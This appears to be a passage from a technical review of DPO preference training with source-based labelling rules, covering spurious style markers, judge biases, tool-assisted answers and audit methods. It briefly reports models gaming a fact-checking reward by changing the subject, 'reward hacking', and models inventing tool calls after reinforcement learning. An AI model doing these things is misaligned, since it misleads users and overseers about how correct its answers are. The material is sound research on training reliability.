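Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown markers by planting one themselves. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions with a reward noted beside each option, 5 for the correct option and 0 for the others. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct letter and the rejected answer was a random wrong one, so every label was correct. At test time, they moved the 5 to a wrong option.

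After training with β = 0.05, the model gave the marked wrong letter the highest score on 80.9% of the questions, compared with 61.9% for β = 0.1. Without the notes, the same wrong letters scored highest on only 6% and 14% of the questions, respectively. The ideal formula for DPO also predicts a stronger effect at the smaller β.

The scores come from the model's next-token predictions, not from finished answers. The DPO models began by reasoning aloud and hadn't reached an answer when the eight-token limit cut them off. By this measure, the model ranked option A first on every question at β = 0.5, so that result gives no information about the cue. At β = 0.1 the model also leaned towards A, but it still followed the cue on 52% to 58% of the questions whose marked option wasn't A.

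The cue in this experiment is in the prompt, while a source marker is in the answer. Anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of the DPO loss, so the model had to connect the note with the letter beside it. A marker in the answer doesn't require that step, so it might be easier to learn. But few natural markers are 100% accurate.

In Jia and Wu's supervised fine-tuning experiments, a cue's reliability in training strongly affected whether the model followed it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model followed a misplaced cue 95% of the time if the cue had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right in half the examples. On GSM8K problems, cue-following was halfway through its rise when the cue was right in roughly 86% to 94% of examples. A marker such as length is right about 82% of the time in the Qwen pairs, which is somewhat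 reassuring because it is below that range. But the training answers in these experiments were always correct, so solving the problem was at least as good a strategy as following the cue. Under a source rule, the marker can predict the label better than correctness does.

Some of the dependence may also have existed before training. A Qwen model fine-tuned on general instructions, with no annotated questions, still chose the marked wrong option in 60% of its written answers. Jia and Wu note that training on annotated questions may partly preserve a tendency that training on unannotated questions suppresses.

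Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found much less damage from planted cues. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO (a related method that learns from answers individually marked good or bad) on three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In each dataset, the cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table gives the accuracy at each level, averaged over the three models.

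| Task and cue | Supervised fine-tuning, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: correct results all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
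| Questions about a document: the chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

DPO may look robust here because it changed the models so little. Its accuracy barely changed even in the last row, where supervised fine-tuning collapsed, but Shuieh and colleagues ran DPO for one pass over the data and supervised fine-tuning for three, at nearly seven times the learning rate. On the document questions, DPO's accuracy stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of the eight datasets, whatever the cue, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the models. Scores for the untrained models would settle this, but the results table doesn't include them.

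Accuracy also can't show whether a model has learned a harmless marker, because a model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer every question correctly. Shuieh and colleagues didn't count how often the cue appeared in the models' answers, so their results show that cues needn't reduce accuracy, but not whether the models learned them.

### Judges reward length and formatting too

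A defender of source rules could object that judges have the same weakness. If GPT-4 tends to pick long answers full of bold text, then a model trained on its choices also learns to produce them, and a developer might as well save the cost of the judge.

The bias is real. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed bold text, a list or emojis from answers and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with the original. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 76% and the one with emojis 87%. People also favor some of these features. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. The preferred answers were also more likely to contain lists (39% against 32%) and bold text (7.6% against 4.5%).

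How much this matters for training depends on how well the feature predicts the label in real pairs, which usually differ in many other ways. The formula that compares a feature's rates on the two sides implies that guessing by bold text would match the Arena users' votes 51.5% of the time. In GPT-4's verdicts for AlpacaEval, 43% of preferred answers had bold text but only 17% of the others did, so the same guess would be right 63% of the time. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, guessing by lists would be right 53% of the time. These rates are all far below the 82% for length in the Qwen pairs. A judge's taste in formatting decides close cases, but when a rule picks answers by source, the chosen source's habits count in its favour in every pair.

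A small share of biased pairs can be enough to change a reward model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list 51% of the time, close to chance. When they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, which probably made the preference easy to learn. Natural pairs with a formatting difference, which also differ in other ways, would be less effective.

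So the objection is a valid warning about judged data, but the two kinds of label are not equivalent. Geng and colleagues saw the opposite ranking. Training on their judge's labels led to longer answers than training on their size rule's labels, which on average favoured the shorter answer. The biases in a source rule's labels depend on its two sources, and in some pairs they are milder than the judge's.

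### Why the two sets of results conflict

Two studies tried a size rule on OLMo 2 models straight after supervised fine-tuning and got sharply different results. Geng and colleagues found that the rule matched the judged data on the 7-billion-parameter version, while Curci and colleagues found no gain on the 1-billion-parameter version.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain this. Curci and colleagues used IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and a 500-problem version of MATH for this model. On the corresponding four tests, Geng and colleagues' scores rose by an average of 6.1 points with the size rule, slightly less than the 7.0 points with the judged data.

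Each team changed something different when it compared a rule with a judge. The table shows the change in each model's average score, on that team's own benchmarks:

| Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Tülu-3-8B-SFT (Geng) | OLMo2-1B-SFT (Curci) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Size rule | +6.2 | −0.1 |
| The same two models | Judge | +5.7 | not tested |
| Many models | Judge | +5.8 | +4.8 |

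The first two rows for Tülu differ only in their labels, but they are not a clean test of the rule. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so relabelling changed fewer than one label in five. A marker that revealed the source perfectly would therefore still predict GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time. In the ideal case, the margin learned for such a marker would be infinite under the rule's labels and about 1.4 nats under GPT-4o's, which is still a strong preference. The two runs scored about the same, but both had plenty of opportunity to learn the larger model's style.

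For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ in both answers and labels. The judged data might have produced better scores because its labels were better, because its answers were better or more varied, or because no marker predicted its labels so well. Relabelling the fixed pairs with the same judge would have filled the empty cell. The rule would be the more likely explanation if scores had then risen, and the answers would be if scores had not changed. A stricter test of the rule alone would also need judged labels balanced so that neither source wins more often.

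Other differences between the two studies may matter as much. Curci and colleagues never tried preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the pairing that worked best for Geng and colleagues, and they don't report the quality delta of their own pairs. They also discarded answers that ran into the length limit, to avoid introducing a bias. But endless repetition, which Geng and colleagues suspect in some of their rejected answers, is a real flaw that a model can learn to avoid. By discarding these answers, Curci and colleagues may have removed some of the most useful differences in quality along with a marker.

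The model's size is a less likely explanation, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, those three were finished assistants, and Geng and colleagues gained only 0.4 points on a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Benchmark scores can't settle the question either. A gain doesn't prove that a model has avoided source markers, because a habit such as working step by step can mark the source and also help with the task. Flat scores could result from strong markers, a small quality delta or a learning rate too low to change much. On the present evidence, the size rule works for some combinations of sources and trained model and fails for others, and nobody has shown that markers are the reason.

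### Many models or the model's own answers

Curci and colleagues recommend training on answers from many models, while Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns safety best from its own answers. Both approaches, though seemingly contradictory, make an answer's source less predictive of its label.

If a source rule picks the preferred answer, someone who knows which model wrote each answer in a pair can always identify the preferred one without reading either. If one model wrote both answers, guessing from the source alone would be right half the time. With a judged pool of many models, the accuracy would fall in between, because strong models win more often than weak ones but not every time.

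Wang and colleagues' results follow this order. Attack success averaged 54% to 57% under the three source rules, 22% to 28% with ranked pools of six or eleven models, and 14% with the model's own ranked answers. Their pools did better than their fixed pairs, as the judged pool did for Curci and colleagues, who didn't test a model's own answers. On this reading, using more models is better than using two fixed ones, and using a single model can be better still if a judge labels its answers.

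Source markers explain the results for the human-labelled pairs less well. Their answers all came from Alpaca models, a family of fine-tuned LLaMA models, so the source should have revealed little about the label. Yet the average attack success rate was 26%, well above the 14% for the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that models learn better from text close to what they would write themselves, does cover this case. The human labels may also have been less consistent than the reward model's. A model's own answers are both closest to its usual writing and free of source markers, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

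Using a single source does not protect against the judge's own biases either. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the same Llama model with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the source could not predict the label. The trained model still used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model's training data had contained neither.

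## The tool-assisted answer: a property the model may be unable to compute

When a large model and a small one answer the same question, both rely on what they learned in training. An answer written with a search engine or a calculator may also contain information that the model didn't have. If a developer always prefers such answers to unaided ones, the labels may be right more often than under a rule based on model size. The trained model could still become less accurate, because it can copy how the answers read without having the information behind them.

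### Four possible lessons

From these pairs, a model could learn any mixture of four things:

- to state facts that it can recall but usually leaves out
- habits such as checking a claim, calculating in steps or admitting doubt
- to call a tool more often, or at better moments
- the look of a researched answer, with citations, exact figures and a confident tone

The content of the training text affects which of these are possible. If the pairs contain only final answers, the model sees no tool calls and can't learn when to make one. If they contain the whole transcript, every chosen answer includes a call and no rejected answer does. The call then identifies the source of every answer, so the model can achieve a low loss by calling a tool for every question, even those it could have answered alone.

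The rule can also discourage the good habit of admitting doubt. A model without a tool has more reason to say it isn't sure, so such admissions will probably be more common among the rejected answers.

### Why correctness can be out of reach

Suppose a question is about the attendance at a match played after the model's training ended. The tool-assisted answer gives 41,306, and the unaided answer gives 38,250. The model can tell the two numbers apart but cannot work out which is right. It can memorize the right number for this match, but that won't help it answer questions about other matches.

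Let $\phi(x,y)$ stand for everything about a prompt and an answer that the model can compute for a new question. The Bayes argument from the ideal case still works with $\phi$ in place of the text, so the best score for an answer is

$$\log\frac{A(\phi)}{B(\phi)}$$

Here $A(\phi)$ is the probability that a tool-assisted answer has those features, and $B(\phi)$ is that probability for an unaided answer. Two answers with the same features must get the same implicit reward, even if one is right and the other is wrong. The model can therefore learn only features that correlate with correctness in the training pairs, such as the presence of an exact figure.

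In the running example, a model that couldn't judge correctness gained citations while its accuracy stayed at 60%. The result can be worse if the unaided model sometimes declines to answer. In another invented example, 95% of the tool-assisted answers about recent events contain an exact figure, and the rest state that the figure is unavailable. Of the unaided answers, 30% contain a guess, which is right one time in a hundred, and the rest are admissions of ignorance. Almost none of the labels are wrong, since a correct figure is better than a guess or an admission.

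An exact figure scores $\log(0.95/0.30) = 1.15$, and an admission scores $\log(0.05/0.70) = -2.64$. With the unaided model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives an exact figure 95% of the time. But if it has no tool, only 1% of its figures are still right, so the share of wrong answers rises from about 30% to 94%. Cleaning the labels wouldn't prevent this.

### Answers the model can check

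A model may be unable to find the factors of 8,051, but if a tool-assisted answer gives them as 83 and 97, the model can multiply them to confirm the result. It can then compute from the text whether the answer is correct, so in principle it can learn to prefer correct answers on new problems too.

A model that can check an answer may still be unable to produce one, so training could raise the implicit reward of the right factors while leaving the model very unlikely to write them. Learning to try candidates and check each one in the written working would help more, because the model could then use its checking ability to produce better answers.

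Most factual questions have no such check. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can verify a mathematical solution or run code, but that no method can reliably and precisely verify a long factual answer. The paper's checker splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each, which a model answering from memory can't do.

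Many facts fall between these extremes. A model may have seen a person's birthplace in training but recall it only some of the time. It then has partial evidence about whether an answer is right, and training could teach it to use that evidence.

### Three test conditions

A single test with the tool switched on can't separate the four lessons. A model that has learned only the look of a researched answer may do well in that test, because the tool supplies real figures and real sources. The differences should appear when a developer also removes the tool, or leaves it in place but makes it return nothing useful:

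| What the model learned | Tool works | No tool | Tool returns nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Little change | More correct facts | More correct facts |
| Checking and admitting doubt | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, more admissions | Notices the problem and reports it |
| Calling the tool | More calls, more correct answers | No gain, perhaps invented calls | More calls, no gain |
| Look of a researched answer | Little visible harm | More figures and citations, many of them wrong | Much the same as with no tool |

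These are predictions, and a real model would probably show a mixture. Each experiment below covers one or two of the conditions, and nobody seems to have published a test of the tool rule under all three.

### The one direct test

Only one published experiment, a small pilot study, appears to test the rule directly. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 495 people, both from memory and with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. It then used DPO to train the model to prefer the retrieval-assisted biographies to the unaided ones, without checking either. For comparison, it also trained a model on pairs of unaided biographies ranked by an automatic fact-checker. The test was to write biographies of 183 other people from memory. FActScore is the average percentage of an answer's claims that the checker finds support for.

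| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Llama-2 7B with retrieval | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-assisted answers | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted over unaided | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |
| DPO, unaided answers ranked by fact-checker | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |

The source rule chose answers that were clearly more accurate on average, but training on its choices produced by far the least accurate model. That model wrote fewer correct claims than the original and 59% more wrong ones. A larger number of claims in the chosen answers doesn't explain the extra errors, since Llama-2 made slightly fewer claims with retrieval than without. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages contained facts unknown to the model, so training on answers based on them encouraged it to write about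 things it didn't know.

Another possible explanation is that DPO made the model less likely to state facts it already had right, because the rule rejected the unaided biographies as a whole even though about two fifths of their claims were correct. Lin and colleagues didn't reverse the labels or keep only the pairs in which retrieval had improved the answer, either of which would have helped separate the two explanations. They also give no score for the trained model with retrieval, so it might have written good biographies when it had sources.

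### Training on unfamiliar facts

Research on supervised fine-tuning supports the explanation Lin and colleagues give. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to give wrong answers about other facts rose in proportion.

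*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found evidence that learning new facts can interfere with a model's knowledge of similar ones. After a model learned that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When a meaningless code replaced the city's name, there was no such effect, even with many new facts. If being trained to produce answers it had no basis for had taught the model a general habit of guessing, the mistakes should have appeared in both cases.

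Like unfamiliar facts, facts that a model has stored only weakly can be a hazard in training. *PRISM* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which training on them led to generic but plausible answers, even when the model contained the relevant knowledge.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) labelled each claim in the training answers as known or unknown to the base model and changed the answers accordingly. In a controlled comparison, this reduced false claims and preserved the model's general abilities. A developer could apply the same idea to the tool rule by removing claims that the model couldn't have produced without the tool, though this would also remove much of what the tool contributed.

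All this work concerns imitation, so it applies to DPO only by analogy. In the pilot study, though, fine-tuning on the retrieval-assisted answers did much less damage than DPO on the pairs.

### Learning to state what the model already knows

Preference training can make a model more factual if both answers come from memory. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, split them into claims and estimated how many were true. In each pair, they preferred the biography with the higher estimate. One version of the method checked claims against Wikipedia. The other used no outside information. It turned each claim into a question, had a language model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as an estimate of truth.

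These are the results for Llama-1 7B on 59 people who weren't in the training data:

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| DPO, claims scored by the model's confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |

The last row shows that the model already had useful evidence about its own errors. It used that evidence mainly to omit claims, since correct claims also fell by almost a quarter. Other results suggest better recall. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2 with the Wikipedia check, correct claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1. Human raters confirmed the gain in accuracy for Llama-1, from 58% to 85%.

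Even training with the Wikipedia check changed the Llama-1 model's style. GPT-4 rated it less conversational than before on 31 of 40 questions. This may be because the model stated facts more directly, or because the preferred biographies in training tended to be plainer.

Later work found that answers can become more accurate but less useful. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per question and paired two that differed in accuracy but had nearly the same length. Together with an earlier round of fine-tuning, this raised the share of correct claims from 45.0% to 67.8%. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

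A model can score well by changing the subject. In early reinforcement learning experiments, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law and then listed many true facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues added a reward for beating the original model's answer, reinforcement learning reached 68.1% accuracy and won 54.4% of comparisons.

A fact-checker also makes errors that a model can exploit. *Mask-DPO* (2025) guards against this by testing its models with a second checker as well as the one that labelled the training data.

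Conventional preference training can have the opposite effect. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 70B to follow instructions better, using the model's own judgments of helpfulness, the number of wrong claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. Adding pairs ranked by factual accuracy limited the rise to 30.3 without making the model less helpful. A judge that favours detailed answers may therefore encourage some of the same behaviour as a tool rule, though it did much less damage here.

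### When the rejected answer is also right

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied pairs that closely resemble those made by the tool rule. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles, so that it stored many of the facts. They then wrote questions about the articles, taking the chosen answers from the source text and the rejected answers from the model's memory.

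About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. Many pairs therefore differed only in style, and DPO lowered the probability of correct answers along with wrong ones. Before DPO, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly. After DPO with the settings from the original DPO paper, it never scored above 52.8%, and extensive tuning raised its score only to 56.5%.

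Their remedy is to have a judge find the pairs in which the rejected answer is right, and to reverse those labels. If a share $p$ of rejected answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. At the start of training, the push towards the style of the chosen answers is then

$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 0$$

This assumes the style difference is the same in every pair. With the reversed labels, accuracy reached 59.2%, or 58.6% averaged over three runs. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat inflated.

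The contrast was much larger on a set of facts that change over time, where 85% of the rejected answers were right. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while DPO with reversed labels raised it to 98.2%.

Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that their method improves the recall of stored facts. That is plausible, but the method also led the model to answer the questions about the articles in about 200 words, writing down the evidence it recalled before choosing an option. A version of DPO that corrects for length produced two-word answers and scored 57.3%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the habit of recalling evidence first, which would be useful but is different from removing the effect of style.

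Their results depend on the first stage of training, when the model stored the facts. A better way of drawing out those facts could help, but it would not help with last week's news, which the model never stored.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

A developer can make the intended property computable by putting the tool's result in the prompt for both answers. The model then has to compute whether an answer agrees with that result.

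Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models to do this with passages that were deliberately false. One passage described the English footballer Bobby Moore as American. The chosen answer followed the passage, and the rejected answer followed the real facts. Both used the same sentence templates, so differences in style were small. On simple questions about such passages, these are the shares of answers that followed the passage:

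| Model | Before | After fine-tuning on the chosen answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The chosen answers were false, so the models evidently learned to follow the passage rather than to give true answers. Without a passage, their TruthfulQA scores changed by at most slightly more than two points. Bi and colleagues didn't test irrelevant passages, and a model that has learned to follow whatever it retrieves could do badly when a search returns one.

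*RPO* adds a related safeguard to its correctness check, keeping a pair only if the retrieved text contains the correct answer. This is meant to teach the model to read the text, which it can also do for new questions.

Putting the evidence in the prompt doesn't guarantee that training will use it. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs. They then repeated the training without the images. The second model did about as well as the first, or slightly better, on a test of whether answers match the image. The first model had apparently learned which answers sound better, whatever the image shows. The scores show that it gained nothing from having the images during training, though they don't prove that it ignored them.

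Their solution adds pairs with the same question and answer but different images. The model learns to give the answer a higher probability with the original image than with a random crop of it. Since the answer is the same in both cases, its wording can't predict the label. They also added a term that keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely. Together, these changes raised Bunny's score on a six-point scale from 2.28 with ordinary DPO to 2.96, and lowered the share of answers with invented content from 56% to 42%.

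Wang and colleagues suggest that the method could work for other kinds of input. For a search tool, a developer could pair the same answer with a passage that supports it and with one that doesn't.

### Learning when to call a tool

Tool calls are easier to learn than facts, since the prompt usually lists the available tools. In *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two solutions to each mathematics problem. One used code as a calculator, and the other turned the whole problem into a program. A stronger model chose the better approach. On a set of competition problems, DPO raised the share of answers containing code from 26.7% to 50.0%, and the share that both contained code and were correct from 6.6% to 26.7%.

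Code use rose even though both solutions in every pair used code, so the labels didn't directly reward it. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the model was right without code, so it's hard to say how much its overall accuracy improved.

A model that has learned to call tools may also do so when it has none. For *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that nobody could fulfil without one of 296 specific tools. They gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one, and counted how often it invented a tool or misused the one it had. They also measured its reward on tasks where the right tools were available:

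| Model | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Reward with the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning on tool use | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with DPO for honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the reward when the tools were present but made the model far less reliable without them. A developer who tested only with working tools would have missed the loss of reliability. Much of the damage seems to come from training the model to reason before it acts. With the same kind of training but no reasoning step, errors with no tool rose only to 41.4%, though the reward also rose only to 0.28.

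For DPO, Yin and colleagues used two kinds of pairs. If the right tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected answer made up a tool and its result. If the tool was available, the chosen answer called it and the rejected answer refused. The preferred behaviour therefore depended on the tool list in the prompt, which the model could read. Under the plain tool rule, by contrast, no pair trains the model to hold back in some cases.

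The honesty pairs undid only part of the damage. The model still made more errors than the original Qwen, and it lost almost half of the reward it had gained from reinforcement learning.

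## How to test what was learned and build better pairs

A developer who uses a source rule can look for source markers in the pairs before training, in the margins during training, and in the finished model. The checks on the pairs come first because they don't require a training run.

### Predicting the label from style

If style alone predicts the label better than the intended property does, the pairs are risky. A simple classifier can measure this:

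1. For each answer, record features of style but not of content, such as length, headings, bold text, lists, links and stock phrases.
2. Train a logistic regression to pick the chosen answer in each pair from these features. Keep all pairs with the same prompt together when splitting the data into training and test sets, as Curci and colleagues did.
3. Compare its test accuracy with how often a perfect judge of the intended property would agree with the rule. Do this for each subject as well as overall.

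In the tool example, the comparison would be 90% for citations against 60% for correctness. The size of that gap matters more than whether a classifier can identify the source, because it nearly always can. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset in which people compare two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A classifier using only word and phrase counts identified which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time. A regression given only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of their models predicted the human choice with an F1 score of 65.8%, while a 7-billion-parameter judge with access to the text, video and audio scored 66.8%. On pairs of similar length, the regression still scored 64.4%.

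A list of features can miss the important one. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers in different subjects. In mathematics, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times higher odds of being chosen. Among prompts that test precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant, which could mean that no marker existed or that the patterns couldn't express it.

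*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an audit that researchers tested on markers they had planted. In one useful step, they compared only answers with the same value of the suspected marker. A criterion that actually tracked a planted word had an AUC of 0.70 overall but 0.50 in these comparisons, while a genuine criterion stayed at 0.59. But the statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria. A blind review of what each criterion measured caught the rest, so a developer should also read some of the pairs.

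### Judging a sample of pairs

To estimate how often the rule is wrong, a developer can draw a few hundred pairs at random, hide the source of each answer and shuffle the order within each pair. A judge then decides which answer is better on the intended property, or calls a tie. In the tool example, a sample of 400 pairs would contain about 128 in which only the tool-assisted answer is correct, 48 in which only the unaided one is, and 224 ties. Leaving out ties, the estimated error rate would be about 27%, give or take 7 points.

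The developer can learn more by sorting the same pairs by marker. In about 40 of the 400, only the wrong answer would have citations, and the rule would mislabel about 39 of those, so the errors would be too concentrated to cancel out.

The marker must not influence the judge, so it helps to remove the citations first or to check answers against a key. The judge may also need the source material. Yamamoto and Kawahara had their judge compare the two answers directly when the question was about a single fact, such as a date. For questions about causes or motives, they also provided the original document, because a rejected answer could give a different reason and still be right.

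A judged sample describes the labels, not what a model will learn from them.

### Control runs

A developer can train the same starting model with the same settings in three separate runs, using the original pairs, those pairs with their labels reversed, and pairs that don't differ in the relevant way. If all three runs produce similar gains, the difference between the sources probably didn't cause them.

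*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used a careful version of this design to test whether DPO could teach a model to reply in the user's own variety of English, such as Singlish. The chosen answer was a restyled copy of the rejected one, so only the style differed. One control paired two standard replies to the same prompts, and another swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers also kept some features of each variety out of training to see whether the model learned the general habit or only the features it had seen. The model adapted more to the user only with the largest number of added pairs, which suggests that a small trial run can miss a marker that would matter at full scale.

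Reversing the labels can't separate the intended property from the marker, because it reverses both. A more specific control would train only on pairs whose answers are equal in the intended property, with the favoured source's answer still marked as chosen. In the tool example, 56% of the pairs would qualify. If a model improved just as much from training on these pairs, the improvement must have come from something other than the difference in correctness.

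### A crossed test for the tool example

The clearest evidence comes from pairs in which the property favours one answer and the marker favours the other. In the emotion dataset, people sometimes preferred the model that usually lost. Yang and colleagues found that the trained judges still chose the usual winner on 63% to 80% of those pairs. A rule that always prefers one source never produces such pairs, so a developer has to write them.

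For the tool example, take a question with a known answer and write one short reply. Make four versions of it by changing only the key fact and adding or removing the same citation:

| | Without citation | With citation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $r_{C0}$ | $r_{C1}$ |
| Wrong | $r_{W0}$ | $r_{W1}$ |

Each $r$ is the implicit reward of that version after training. The average effects of correctness and of the citation are

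$$E_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(r_{C0}-r_{W0})+(r_{C1}-r_{W1})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{cite}} = \tfrac12\big[(r_{C1}-r_{C0})+(r_{W1}-r_{W0})\big]$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly $r_{C0}-r_{W1}$, the lead of the correct answer without a citation over the wrong answer with one. These are the values for three ideal models trained on the tool pairs:

| What the model learned | Effect of correctness | Effect of citations | Lead of correct, uncited answer |
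|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.98 | 4.39 | −3.41 |
| Citations only | 0 | 4.39 | −4.39 |

The last two models would both score zero on a test that only counted how often the correct, uncited answer won. With all four versions, the developer can see that one of these models did learn about correctness.

A few precautions make the results easier to trust:

- **Include questions the model can't answer**, such as the attendance at a match played after its training ended. The effect of correctness should be close to zero there. If it isn't, the wrong answers probably look different from the correct ones, for example because their figures are rounder.
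- **Control for length.** Adding a citation makes the answer longer, so some test answers should instead get a neutral phrase of the same length.
- **Check the starting model.** The implicit reward measures only what training changed. The reference model may already have favoured citations, which its plain log-probabilities would show.

Moya and colleagues use two related measures. The first is the accuracy on pairs where the marker agrees with quality minus the accuracy on pairs where it disagrees. The second is the average change in a model's score when only the marker changes.

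The developer should test the model's answers both with and without the marker. The models that Jia and Wu fine-tuned on annotated questions averaged 72% to 78% accuracy without the annotation, but got almost every question wrong when it marked a wrong option. A model's preference between finished texts doesn't show what it will write, so the developer should also have it answer new questions without a tool, and count both the correct answers and the citations.

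### Comparing margins with the property

A developer can also watch whether the margin and the intended property improve together. Margins should come from pairs outside the training set, because a model can raise the margins on training pairs by memorizing them. The judged sample is useful here if the developer keeps it out of training. These are the average margins that the three ideal models would give its pairs:

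| What the model learned | Tool-assisted answer more correct | Equal | Unaided answer more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Citations only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A large average margin on equal pairs means the model has learned something besides correctness. The differences between the columns show how much it has learned about correctness.

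Benchmark scores at the same checkpoints complete the comparison, but flat scores have more than one possible explanation. The pattern that Curci and colleagues call reward hacking could also occur if the model had learned to recognize better answers but not to write them.

### Pooling sources

If these tests reveal a problem, one remedy is to take answers from many models instead of two. Proposition 2 of Curci and colleagues explains why this might help. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the rate at which the source of the chosen answer uses a marker, minus the rate for the source of the rejected answer. Guessing the label from the marker is then right with probability

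$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_i[\Delta_i]\,\big|$$

$\Delta_i$ is the same for every pair when there are two fixed sources, but with a pool, positive and negative gaps can cancel. They cancel completely if the choice between answers depends only on the intended property and the marker is unrelated to that property across the pool.

To test pooling without a judge, Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their scores on instruction-following, mathematics and coding, divided them into three tiers, and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. They also tried a smaller pool of seven models with a size rule. These are the changes in average benchmark score:

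| Trained model | Average of five fixed pairs | Seven models, size rule | Nine models, tiers | Many models, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
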